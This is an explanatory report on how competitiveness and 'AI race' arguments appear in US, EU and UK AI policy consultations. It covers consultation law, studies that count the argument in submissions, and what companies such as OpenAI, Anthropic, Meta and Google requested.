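# Competitiveness arguments in AI policy consultations and their influence in the US, EU and UK

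## What is a competitiveness argument, and where do governments receive it?

Before a government makes rules for artificial intelligence (AI), it often asks companies, trade associations, universities, charities and private citizens for their views. Their responses are called submissions, or comments in the US. Some respondents write about the technology's effects on users or workers. Others make a competitiveness argument, which is a claim that a government should adopt or reject a policy because of its effect on a country's or bloc's position against rivals in AI. For example, a firm makes a competitiveness argument if it opposes a safety-testing law on the grounds that the cost would let Chinese developers catch up, but not if it objects only to the cost.

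Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. At a hearing in January 2026, Republican congressman Blake Moore worried that talk of the race had become commonplace and asked what strategies lay behind it, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026).

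Governments often hear the argument, but they do not necessarily act on it. Even when a government adopts a policy that a company asked for, the company's reasons may not have influenced the decision, because officials may already have wanted that policy.

### The premises

The usual competitiveness argument has three premises: a rival is close, the rule in question slows domestic firms, and falling behind the rival would do serious harm. The conclusion is that the government should drop or rewrite the rule. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made this whole argument in March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan. As Abiri shows in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the company described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and warned that state AI laws could burden American developers. It linked those burdens to a weaker economy and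 weaker national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government.

Abiri, a law professor, argues that the conclusion holds only if the speed gained by dropping a rule produces a lasting lead, the rule really slows innovation, and the security that comes with the lead outweighs any danger the rule would have reduced. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, which Abiri takes as evidence that leads do not last. An opponent of regulation can cite the same figure to show that the rival is close, but then has to explain why the next lead would last when the previous one did not.

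The argument can also favour more regulation. Supporters of export controls on advanced chips claim that the controls slow the rival, and accept some cost to domestic sellers. At a January 2026 hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the Trump administration of ceding America's advantages in the AI race by letting some AI chips go to China. Republicans quoted by Roll Call cited the same race to argue for lighter regulation, faster permits and more coal power.

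Companies also disagree about chips. Nvidia, which sells them, calls export controls misguided, while Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants tighter controls. Part of the dispute is over what it means to win the AI race. If it means being first to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work, then denying China chips helps. Transformer contrasts this with the view of David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, that winning means the world runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell more chips. Two respondents can therefore agree that America must win the race and still ask for opposite policies.

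### The main forms

American politicians most readily present the competitiveness argument as a race with China. Announcing a hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." A year earlier, a website aimed at Californians and funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz carried the claim that SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would let China take the lead. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, describes industry and national security figures using the race to argue against antitrust and privacy rules. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found the same argument in Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024 and calls it AI nationalism. Industry witnesses treated hostility between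 countries as inherent and linked unfettered development to American values, a link that several senators then adopted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is harsher, and likens the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which well-informed groups with a stake in rivalry exaggerated foreign threats.

A second form concerns investment or firms moving abroad. Anthropic told the White House in 2025 that without enough electricity "U.S. developers may be forced to relocate overseas." The rival in this form can be any country with cheaper power or looser law, not only an adversary. Abiri cites a European example, a May 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might leave the EU if its regulations proved too strict.

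Companies that operate in many places complain about the cost of differing rules. OpenAI's 2025 submission objected to the number of state AI laws and asked for preemption, in which federal law or policy overrides state law on the same subject. By Fortune's count (2025), more than 700 state bills were under consideration at the time. Complying with fifty sets of rules costs money whether or not a company has foreign rivals, but respondents often bring up a rival anyway. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. In Europe, the European Commission itself makes the same complaint. In *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), it says that fragmented application of EU law undermines competitiveness, and it calls for more rules that member states cannot add to.

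Dependence on foreign technology mainly worries countries that buy their AI from others. The argument is that a foreign supplier or its government could raise the price or cut off the service, so the country should build its own. In Europe and Britain the supplier is usually American. Xi Jinping made the argument for China in April 2025 when he urged officials to master high-end chips and foundational software. Americans tend to see dependence from the seller's side. Stephan Lang, a former US ambassador for communications policy, told Roll Call that one school of thought favors getting China to rely on American technology instead of keeping it from developing its own.

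Finally, some respondents reverse the claim about cost and say that trusted or well-secured AI wins markets. They might argue, for example, that hospitals will buy the system whose safety a regulator has checked. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde made an earlier version of this argument in environmental economics in 1995, when they wrote that well-designed rules can prompt innovations that offset some or all of the cost of compliance. Abiri extends the idea to AI, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors. This is still a competitiveness argument, because respondents who make it judge a rule by whether it brings national advantage. Counting only calls for deregulation would therefore leave out some competitiveness arguments.

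### Where governments receive it, and what they owe in return

US agencies have the strongest duties to respondents when they make binding rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must give notice of a proposed rule, let interested people submit written data, views or arguments, and consider these before it issues the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The Act does not expressly require a reply, but courts added that duty, as Levin explains in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (2025). For decades judges treated an agency's silence on an important objection as a sign of arbitrary decision-making, and in 2015 the Supreme Court stated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* that an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments." A company that argues in a rulemaking that a proposed rule will let China take over the market can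 therefore expect an answer if the point is significant, and can ask a court to set the rule aside if the agency doesn't give one.

An agency can respond to a comment without being influenced by it. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, which Love attributes to their wanting a record that will stand up in court.

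A request for information, or RFI, carries none of these duties. It is an open call for views that need not lead to a rule, and the Act's notice requirement does not cover general statements of policy. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) is typical. Respondents could send up to 15 pages at their own expense, and officials promised only to take the comments into consideration. Respondents also had to agree that the government could reuse their text "without attribution", so the plan could copy a whole sentence without naming its source. The notice set the goal in advance, which was to sustain and enhance America's AI dominance and to keep burdensome requirements from hampering private innovation. That framing gives respondents good reason to argue in terms of national advantage, so the presence of the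 argument in their replies is weaker evidence of what they care about than it would be if the question had been neutral.

The difference between the two procedures matters because much American consultation on AI has ended without a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 federal dockets on AI, each the public file for one proposal or request. It included only dockets that had drawn some government response, such as a report or guidance, yet many of these had produced no regulation. The researchers concluded that they had no outcome they could use to test the comments' influence. In ordinary rulemaking, a scholar can compare the proposed rule with the final one and read the agency's reasons for each change. An RFI may lead only to a plan or a report, whose drafters have no duty to explain which suggestions they adopted or who made them.

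The European Commission drafts EU laws and consults mostly before publishing a proposal. A call for evidence describes a problem and the Commission's intended approach, and invites free-form replies. Agence Europe reported in January 2026 that one call, on the Commission's own lawmaking methods, ran for four weeks. It drew 288 submissions, including 122 from business associations and companies, 65 from NGOs and 12 from trade unions. A public consultation normally runs for 12 weeks and usually includes a questionnaire.

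The Commission answers respondents collectively. For its consultation on EU product law, it planned to publish a factual summary eight weeks after closing and later a synopsis report explaining how the input shaped the initiative, according to LexisNexis's notice, *Commission launches consultation on New Legislative Framework revision*. The synopsis report accompanies the impact assessment, the Commission's study of a proposal's likely effects. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then amend the proposal, often heavily, and a company that failed to persuade the Commission in the consultation can make the same argument to them.

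These commitments rest largely on the Commission's own guidelines, which it is now rewriting with competitiveness as one of its stated aims. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, notes that the plans would let the Commission cut the standard 12-week consultation period by up to six weeks. The Commission could also still depart from some standards in cases of extreme urgency. It told critics in 2026 that such shortcuts would remain "strictly limited and properly documented" and that it would carry out more impact assessments than before. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, replied in *The Commission's response to our demand* (2026) that the definition of urgency is broad enough to excuse almost anything. It pointed to recent deregulation packages, for which the Commission had held narrower meetings aimed at business instead of consulting widely. If that is right, competitiveness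 has become a reason to consult fewer people, as well as an argument made in consultations.

British law starts from a different place. The common law imposes no general duty to consult, as the Court of Appeal restated in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023). A duty arises when a statute creates one, when a promise or settled practice has led people to expect consultation, or when failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair. But a public body that does consult must do it properly, even if it had no need to begin. The tests come from a 1985 case about school closures, *Gunning*, and the Supreme Court endorsed them in 2014:

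- the proposals must still be at a formative stage;
- the government must give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently;
- it must allow adequate time;
- it must conscientiously take the responses into account.

A minister may favour one option from the start, so long as the decision remains open. The law does not require a reply to each significant point, as American rulemaking does, though the government's own guidance asks departments to publish a response. The *Gunning* tests apply only if an exercise counts as a consultation. In *Eveleigh*, the High Court quashed a national disability strategy because the survey that preceded it failed the tests, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision, holding that they did not apply to the survey. A department that gathers general views on AI before it has a proposal may likewise have few legal duties to its respondents.

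### What disclosure records contain

Much lobbying happens outside consultations, and each jurisdiction keeps some record of it.

| Record | Subject | Contacts | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quarterly lobbying report | Broad issue areas, with specific bills or topics | Houses of Congress and agencies, without the officials' names | One total for the quarter, usually rounded to the nearest $10,000 |
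| EU Transparency Register entry | The organisation's interests and the EU laws it follows | Links to its published meetings with the Commission | Yearly lobbying costs, usually as a range |
| UK ministerial meeting record | A short statement of purpose | Minister, organisation and date | None |

The American total covers everything a company lobbied on, from taxes to immigration, so it doesn't show how much the company spent on AI. Britain also has a register of consultant lobbyists, but it covers only firms for hire and their clients, not companies' own staff. None of the three records in the table has a field for the reasons a lobbyist gave. An entry that reads "artificial intelligence" could refer to a warning about China, a request for a government contract or a plea for stricter rules. The EU comes closest to recording arguments, because since 2025 the Commission's managers have had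 to publish minutes of their meetings with lobbyists. Elsewhere, a researcher who wants to know what a company said has to match the record's date and subject to a submission, a hearing transcript or a document obtained through a freedom of information request.

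## How often do competitiveness arguments appear?

Lobbying records usually leave out the reasons lobbyists gave, but published submissions include them, so a researcher could count how many submissions make a competitiveness argument. Several groups have done similar counts, mostly using the comments the White House received in 2025 on its AI Action Plan. They sorted respondents by general outlook, sorted recommendations by topic, or looked for recurring justifications in news reports. Their results suggest that the argument is common among technology companies and uncommon among the private individuals who sent most of the comments, but don't include a percentage for either group.

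### Counts of the AI Action Plan comments

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, analysed all 10,068 comments that the government published. They read 45 submissions closely and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a large language model, to classify the whole set. The model discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, such as "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" After the researchers corrected a few errors by hand, 9,583 comments remained: 16 from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from Civil Society.

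These groups are broader than their names suggest. Big Tech is a fixed list of sixteen companies that includes Lockheed Martin, Uber and Verizon. Small Tech means all other technology companies, plus venture capital firms. Civil Society covers everyone else, including private individuals, charities, universities, governments, every trade association, and large companies outside the technology sector such as JPMorgan Chase and Boeing. It therefore groups business lobbies such as the US Chamber of Commerce with individuals such as artists worried about copyright.

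Most comments in that group came from individuals. The American think tank IFP counted 9,313 comments from individuals in the same collection for *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Even if all 485 discarded comments came from individuals, individuals would still account for about 95 percent of the comments in Civil Society. About 95 percent of the individuals' comments concerned AI and copyright, by IFP's count, and more than 90 percent were very short, negative and without policy substance. A percentage for Civil Society as a whole would therefore barely change if every trade association in it started or stopped warning about China.

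Carvão and colleagues had the model assign each comment a primary and a secondary "worldview" from a list of six: Accelerationist, Responsible AI Advocate, Open AI Innovator, Safety Advocate, Public Interest AI and National Security Hawk. The model assigned 18,703 labels in total, with only one each for 463 comments, many of them flat rejections of AI. None of the six worldviews corresponds to the competitiveness argument, but the full published prompt lists phrases typical of each, and phrases about national rivalry appear under two of them.

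| Worldview | Listed phrases about national rivalry | Other listed phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | "compete with China", "maintain global dominance" | "cut red tape", "boost productivity" |
| National Security Hawk | "global technology race", "national competitiveness" | "cyberwarfare", "intelligence agency" |

Another rule in the prompt assigns talk of a "global AI race" or "technological dominance" to the National Security Hawks. The prompt also required the model to infer each respondent's underlying priorities, so it was not simply matching words. Still, it had to split one kind of argument between two labels based on small differences in wording or emphasis.

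GenAI Collective (2025) makes a competitiveness argument that would be hard to classify. Drawing on surveys and interviews within its own network, it urged the government to treat data as a strategic asset "in order to ensure dominance over China in the AI arms race." The words about dominance over China resemble the Accelerationist phrases, while the prompt's definition of a National Security Hawk mentions the AI arms race. If the model gave the comment both labels, adding the two totals would count it twice.

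Counting each comment with either label once would remove the duplication, but the count would still include some comments that are not mainly about competitiveness. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, warned that AI had given unsophisticated attackers the abilities of a nation-state. This is a national security argument, but it mainly concerns attackers rather than America's standing against a competitor. The count would also miss some competitiveness arguments that fit under other labels. IBM wrote that restricting open-source AI too heavily "will only slow our ability to win this technological race," which Carvão and colleagues discuss as an example of the Open AI Innovator worldview. Because the model recorded at most two worldviews per comment, it could also miss a competitiveness argument in a long submission that was mostly about other things.

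The reliability of the labels is also uncertain. Before choosing Gemini, which was cheaper, Carvão and colleagues compared its answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed on the type of institution about 99 percent of the time and on worldview about 85 percent. The researchers do not say whether both worldviews had to match. They also give one rate for all kinds of respondents, so the models could have disagreed much more often about companies. If 80 of every 100 comments were brief complaints about copyright and the models agreed on all of them, they would need to agree on only five of the other 20 to reach 85 percent.

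Two models can also agree and both be wrong. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) argues that getting the same measurement again does not prove that it measures the intended thing. If two models both treat any mention of China as a sign of a National Security Hawk, their agreement does not show whether the respondents were making an argument about policy. Comparing the models' labels with those of careful human readers would be a better test.

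The close reading of 45 submissions is more informative about companies. Carvão and colleagues found that nearly all industry respondents wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI, though they disagreed about how. This is good evidence that national leadership was a standard theme in the industry submissions they read, but weaker evidence that companies used it to justify their proposals, since a company can praise American leadership in its opening paragraph and then argue on other grounds. The researchers also favoured large or well-known organisations when choosing the 45 submissions, instead of sampling at random, so a percentage from this group would not apply to all respondents.

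IFP instead counted recommendations. Its analysts used AI to extract 4,784 of them from 721 submissions by organisations, then tagged each with one or more of 20 topics. Infrastructure was a topic of 1,129 recommendations, and export controls of 194, or about 4 percent. Most of the recommendations on export controls were to strengthen the controls or make them work better, and many others were to reduce the harm to American companies.

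Export controls are the closest of these topics to competition between countries, but 194 is not a count of competitiveness arguments, because the topics describe what respondents asked for and not why. An organisation might want faster permits for power lines because China is building faster, because electricity is expensive, or for both reasons. In each case, the request would add one recommendation to the infrastructure total. Similarly, a respondent could support export controls to keep chips from a hostile army without saying anything about American industry.

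*AI in every home*, by two staff members of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also looked at organisations, counting 755 comments from companies, nonprofits, universities and other bodies. It described the respondents as generally split, with some supporting the administration's focus on innovation to maintain American leadership and others wanting more emphasis on federal guardrails, but gave no percentages. This description suggests that competitiveness was a major theme among organisations but not a universal one, although calls for guardrails can rest on competitiveness too.

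### A count from news reports

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives competitiveness its own category, but it covers news articles rather than consultation submissions. The paper is about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The researchers examined 100 articles, 25 drawn at random from a collection they had built and 75 from Reuters. The Reuters articles came from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, chosen around international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. Two people annotated each article, recording the methods of influence it described and any narrative that served to justify them.

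Such a narrative appeared in 49 of the 100 articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15. "National interest", a category that includes talk of "the AI race", came third, so it must have appeared in 12 to 15 articles. Competitiveness came fourth, with 12.

A competitiveness argument could fall under either of the last two categories, and one article could contain both narratives. Depending on the overlap, between 12 and 27 of the 100 articles had at least one. That range is a rough guide to how often the argument appeared, because the researchers' competitiveness category includes claims about productivity, which need not involve a foreign rival. But they recorded only narratives that they thought justified industry influence, so they might have left out a company that cited China in support of tighter export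 controls.

The competitiveness narrative appeared in six of the 25 articles (24 percent) that the researchers had collected themselves while looking for examples of capture, but in only six of the 75 Reuters articles (8 percent). The Reuters figure is therefore the better estimate for ordinary news coverage of AI regulation.

The annotations also involved a good deal of judgement. Before discussing their answers, the two annotators recorded exactly the same methods of influence, such as lobbying or hiring former officials, for only 21 of the 100 articles. They had at least one method in common for 44 more and none for the other 35. They then settled their differences by going back to the evidence and dropped any method on which they could not agree. The study reports no rate of initial agreement for the narratives, which annotators wrote down in their own words and the team later grouped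 into 11 themes.

Even a reliable count of articles would not show how often companies make competitiveness arguments to governments. Journalists choose which statements to quote, and a minister's speech may get more coverage than many submissions combined. In eight of the 12 articles with the competitiveness narrative, the annotators also recorded a government adopting the industry's framing of the issue. Some of the 12 may therefore reflect officials' public statements more than companies' submissions.

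### How the denominator changes the answer

Even if a researcher could reliably identify competitiveness arguments, the percentage would depend on which submissions were included. In a hypothetical example, a US collection contains 13,698 comments on AI. Removing short comments, duplicates and files without usable text leaves 2,664, of which 709 come from businesses. If all 709 made a competitiveness argument and no other comments did, the argument would appear in 5 percent of the full collection, 27 percent of the filtered collection and 100 percent of the business comments.

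All three figures would be correct, but each covers a different set of comments. The 5 percent covers everything the government received, which matters to someone asking what the public cares about. The 27 percent covers the longer, distinct comments that an official might study. Only the last figure shows how businesses argue. A newspaper could use the same data to report that the argument was rare or that every company used it.

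The Action Plan comments would produce a similar gap. If all 755 organisations counted by the IAPP had made the argument and no individuals had, it would have appeared in 7.5 percent of the 10,068 comments. Filtering makes the comparison harder, because researchers disagree about which comments are substantive. Carvão and colleagues kept 9,583 comments after removing those without meaningful policy input, about 13 times as many as the 721 submissions from organisations that IFP considered most likely to contain substantive ideas.

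Comparisons between countries are even harder, because consultations attract different mixes of respondents. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared responses to government calls for comment on AI in three countries. Individuals made up 36 percent of respondents in Australia, and about 74 percent and 1.4 percent in the other two countries. The study attributes the gap to differences in how governments publicised and designed the consultations, and in people's concerns about AI. A competitiveness argument that businesses made at the same rate everywhere would look much rarer in the country where individuals sent three-quarters of the responses. A fair comparison of the US, the EU and the UK would have to compare businesses with businesses and individuals with individuals.

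### The missing figures for the EU and UK

None of these studies counts competitiveness arguments in submissions to the EU or the UK. Birhane and colleagues searched for articles about both, but their results describe press coverage. The available European research on submissions sorts them by topic. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project in which Di Porto and colleagues used software to group 830 responses to consultations on the AI Act and two other EU digital laws. Because the software grouped whole documents, a cluster about innovation could contain one company that feared American competition and another that only wanted research grants.

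The prompt in *Reproducibility is not construct validity* has a similar limitation. It asks a language model to rate texts about the AI Act for concern about safety and rights and for emphasis on explainability and trust. One sample text, which objects to stifling innovation with bureaucratic oversight, scores zero on all three scales and receives the topic label "innovation-policy". That label would not distinguish warnings about falling behind China from complaints about paperwork.

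### What a sound count would need

The method of Bertaglia and colleagues is a better starting point, though they built it for another subject. They analysed 4,322 responses to the European Commission's 2025 consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law on issues such as manipulative website design and hard-to-cancel subscriptions. Most responses were short texts typed into a web form, and the rest included longer attachments.

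Their system converts the attachments to text and divides them into paragraphs. A language model then reads each paragraph or web response and assigns topics from a list of seven, adding a new one if none fits. For every topic, it must copy at least one exact supporting quotation. The system links each quotation to the original submission. This produced 15,368 topic labels and 20,951 quotations. The researchers found matches in the source texts for 99.1 percent of the quotations.

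Readers can check each result more easily than they could check a label for a whole document. Someone who doubts that a trade association made a competitiveness argument can read the quoted sentence and disagree. But the 99.1 percent figure shows only that nearly all the quotations are genuine. A model can copy a sentence exactly and still misclassify it, and Bertaglia and colleagues leave a systematic evaluation of the topics to future work.

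To adapt the method, a researcher would replace the consumer-law topics with a definition of the competitiveness argument. Each quotation, with its surrounding text, should include both the policy and the claim about rivals. The GenAI Collective's sentence about China would count, but a statement that America leads the world in AI would count only if the respondent used it to support or oppose a policy. A keyword search would be a poor substitute because it could pick up unrelated statements and miss relevant ones. Andreessen Horowitz told the White House that speculative rules could "cripple competition", which in context appears to mean competition between companies. A warning that developers will move abroad might contain no form of the word "compete".

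Recording the form of each argument and the policy it supports would also help. Otherwise, warnings about China that support export controls would be counted together with those that oppose safety tests, and readers might mistake the total for support for deregulation. These categories should be fixed before the main count. When Bertaglia and colleagues let their model generate new topics, it produced 1,458 labels, many of them near-duplicates, which they had to merge into 224. Without fixed categories, a model labelling competitiveness arguments might likewise separate "AI race" from "American leadership" and "falling behind China".

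People would then need to check a sample with plenty of submissions from organisations, so that thousands of easy cases did not hide mistakes in the difficult ones. At least two people should code the sample independently and report how often they agreed before discussing it. They should also read some passages where the model found nothing, because checking only its quotations would not reveal the arguments it missed. Bertaglia and colleagues warn that their system does badly on tables, lists of policy recommendations and short formulaic statements, all of which are common in submissions from companies and trade associations.

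The results should give the number of submissions containing the argument separately from the number of times it appears. A 15-page submission can repeat a point ten times, so counting every repetition would give long documents extra weight. Identical letters from an organised campaign also need care, because removing the copies leaves a count of the distinct arguments the government received but not of how many people supported each one.

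The count should also cover more than one consultation. The White House referred to American dominance in its request, so comparing the same organisations' answers to a more neutral request would show how much of their language came from the government's wording.

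## Who makes the argument, and what do they ask for?

In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It performed about as well as some leading American models. Soon afterwards the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Several respondents cited R1 as a sign that the United States could lose its lead, but they used it to support different requests. OpenAI wanted access to copyrighted training data, Meta wanted to keep publishing its models, Anthropic wanted the government to test models, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted light rules for startups.

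All four accepted that America must stay ahead, but they disagreed about how. Their answers included more data, more chips than America's rival, and more users abroad.

### State laws and safety testing

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, argued against state AI laws on the grounds that states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the laws burden only the American side. This is most plausible for a model like R1, which Californians can download from a developer with no office in the state. Lehane proposed exempting companies that work voluntarily with the federal government from state rules on the security of frontier models, the most capable ones. He gave California's SB 1047 as an example of such rules, and acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

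Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models because fragmented rules would, it argued, slow development. Google said some foreign governments were planning burdens that would mainly affect American companies, and it wanted Washington to deter them. It also proposed "home government" testing, in which a developer's own government would assess a model for national security risks and other countries would accept the result. OpenAI likewise asked officials to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their legal regimes on American firms.

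a16z's argument involves two kinds of competition, one between startups and large companies and the other between the US and China. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, argued that rules on how companies build models hurt startups most, because some have no lawyer on staff. They wanted the government to punish harmful uses of AI under existing law instead, and to put federal officials, not the states, in charge of the national market for models. A rule that helps Google against a startup does not necessarily help China against the US, but they connected the two by claiming that startups drive American technological leadership and had produced all of the recent cutting-edge AI products. If large companies could lead just as well, such a rule might harm a16z's investments without harming the country's position.

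The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a national business lobby, put less weight on foreign rivals. It opened its letter by endorsing President Trump's stated aims of "economic competitiveness and national security", but concentrated on growth at home. Its own research found that the share of small businesses using generative AI almost doubled between 2023 and 2024, to 40 percent. The Chamber favoured listing the laws that already apply to AI and filling only the gaps. When the White House published its plan, the Chamber's Richards (2025) praised it for setting the country up to "win the global AI race."

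Anthropic (2025) argued for a larger government role in AI to keep the US ahead. It expected systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines as early as late 2026 or 2027, and said officials needed to know what such systems could do for America or its adversaries. In Anthropic's tests, DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the user's malicious intent was clear. The company asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, and to develop national security tests for powerful foreign and domestic models.

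These positions are closer than they first appear. OpenAI and Google also wanted federal agencies to be able to evaluate models, but on a voluntary basis. Anthropic said that developers should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks, and that the government first needed the means to gather that evidence. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, whose author discloses that his partner works at Anthropic, reads the submission as an attempt to interest the administration in AI risks by describing them as matters of national security. If so, Anthropic's language partly reflects what it thought officials would listen to.

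### Training data and copyright

AI companies train their models on large amounts of text, images and other material, much of it under copyright. In the United States they rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some uses without the owner's permission. Lehane argued that Chinese developers would use copyrighted works whatever the law said, and that if American companies could not do the same, "the race for AI is effectively over." He asked the government to intervene in policy debates and lawsuits where it saw a threat to innovation, and to resist foreign copyright rules that would slow American firms.

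Google defended fair use too, partly because it lets developers avoid long and unpredictable negotiations with data owners. a16z asked the administration to clarify that existing law protects training. According to Platformer, Meta went further and wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use.

Some support came from outside the industry. Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argued in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (2025) that a ruling against fair use for training would go against precedent and sound policy, and that the government must be ready to act if courts issued one.

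In his warning, Lehane compares Chinese companies that can use everything with American companies that have no fair use rights, leaving out the possibility that American companies could pay for licences. Platformer called it absurd to suggest that the country would immediately lose to China if they had to pay. More than 400 Hollywood figures, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, argued for licensing in their own submission, writing that AI companies could negotiate with copyright holders "just as every other industry does."

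The Hollywood signatories also appealed to the national interest. They described "copyright protections that have helped America flourish", presenting copyright as an economic asset that the government would damage by helping AI companies. This comes close to a competitiveness argument, although they credited copyright with making the country prosperous rather than keeping it ahead of a rival. Officials who accepted both sides' claims would have to decide which industry mattered more to the nation, and they could not decide that from the goal of American leadership alone.

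### Chips and open models

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and capped the number of advanced AI chips many of them could buy. The companies responded in different ways.

Anthropic wanted tighter limits, and asked the government to reduce the number of chips that buyers in second-tier countries could order without a licence. It said the rule allowed orders of up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $40 million, and that smugglers could exploit this. It also wanted controls on the H20, which Nvidia was selling to China. The H20 is worse than the H100 for initial training but very good at generating text, and developers need to generate a lot of text when they use reinforcement learning to improve a model. Anthropic also proposed that countries with a high risk of smuggling be required to sign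 agreements with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.

OpenAI accepted the three tiers and strict controls on China, but wanted many more countries in the top tier and no caps on how much computing power those countries could buy. It argued that America leads if as much of the world as possible builds on American systems. Google objected that the rule could undermine competitiveness by disproportionately burdening American cloud providers.

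The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, was more critical of the controls. In comments that TechTarget quoted, it said they were meant to weaken China's AI sector but were "increasingly disadvantaging U.S. firms instead", and it cited DeepSeek's rise as a sign that China could innovate despite them. But if the controls left out a chip as useful as the H20, as Anthropic maintained, Chinese progress might show that they were too loose.

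Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, the trained parameters that determine how they behave, and mainly feared that the government would restrict their export. It argued that developers around the world will build on whichever open models are available, and that if those are Chinese, China will set the standard and spread authoritarian values. Anthropic, by contrast, recommended export restrictions on "certain model weights". Anyone can download an open model, so it can also help China directly. Platformer noted that researchers had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military, which Meta did not mention.

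R1 made Meta's argument more vivid, but Meta was already making it before R1 came out. Meta (2024) told the Commerce Department in March 2024 that making American technology the standard for developers worldwide would bring decades of national leadership. Platformer wrote that both Meta and OpenAI used DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before anyone had heard of it. R1 is therefore unlikely to have led either company to its position. It may still have mattered, because a strong Chinese open model was the kind of competitor that Meta's argument assumed.

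The think tank IFP (2025) asked for both openness and control in a single submission. It requested support for American open models, a fast system for evaluating models' national security risks, and better export controls.

### Researchers, and critics of the race

Research institutions argued that science and openness keep a country ahead. Stanford CRFM, RegLab and HAI (2025), three university research centres, recommended promoting open innovation "as a strategic advantage for U.S. competitiveness" and scientific innovation as a way to maintain leadership. Ai2 (2025), a research institute that builds open models, asked the government to fund "multiple types of institutions" in the US and to help them share models, data and code. Ai2 could itself receive such funding, so research institutes, like companies, can benefit from what they request.

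Other groups think national rivalry is the wrong test for AI policy. The consumer group Public Citizen, for example, responded to the finished Action Plan with *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections*, which accused the administration of putting corporate interests and "geopolitical posturing" ahead of the public's safety and well-being. It also objected to withholding federal funds from states with burdensome AI laws. Someone who takes this view can accept that a state law slows American developers and still support the law because the protection may be worth the delay, so evidence about China's progress would not answer their objection.

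Public Knowledge, which responded to the original request, also has different priorities. Its senior policy counsel, Garcia (2025), told officials that the group advocates for free expression, consumer rights and the prevention of monopolies in digital markets. For a group with those aims, a policy that strengthened America by entrenching a few large companies would have a serious drawback.

### How closely do requests follow business interests?

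Each of the main business respondents made at least one request that would help its own business or its members.

| Respondent | Request | Interest it serves |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fair use for training; exemption from state laws on frontier models | Trains frontier models on copyrighted works |
| Google | Lighter export rules for cloud providers; resistance to foreign rules | Sells cloud and AI services abroad |
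| Meta | No export controls on open models | Publishes its models for download |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls; government testing | Competes with Chinese developers, sells no chips, and already tests its models |
| a16z | Light rules for startups | Invests in AI startups |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Reliance on existing law | Represents businesses that use AI |

a16z is open about its interest, describing itself in a later submission on science policy as a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers (a16z, 2025).

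Some of the smaller requests fit the companies' own interests even more closely. OpenAI proposed a faster route for approving AI tools for federal use. It suggested that the criteria could include being incorporated in the US and having one's own model in the top 20 on a recognised benchmark, which OpenAI would easily have met. Google asked the government to use several cloud suppliers and to combat "anticompetitive licensing and bundling practices", which would help Google win business from established vendors.

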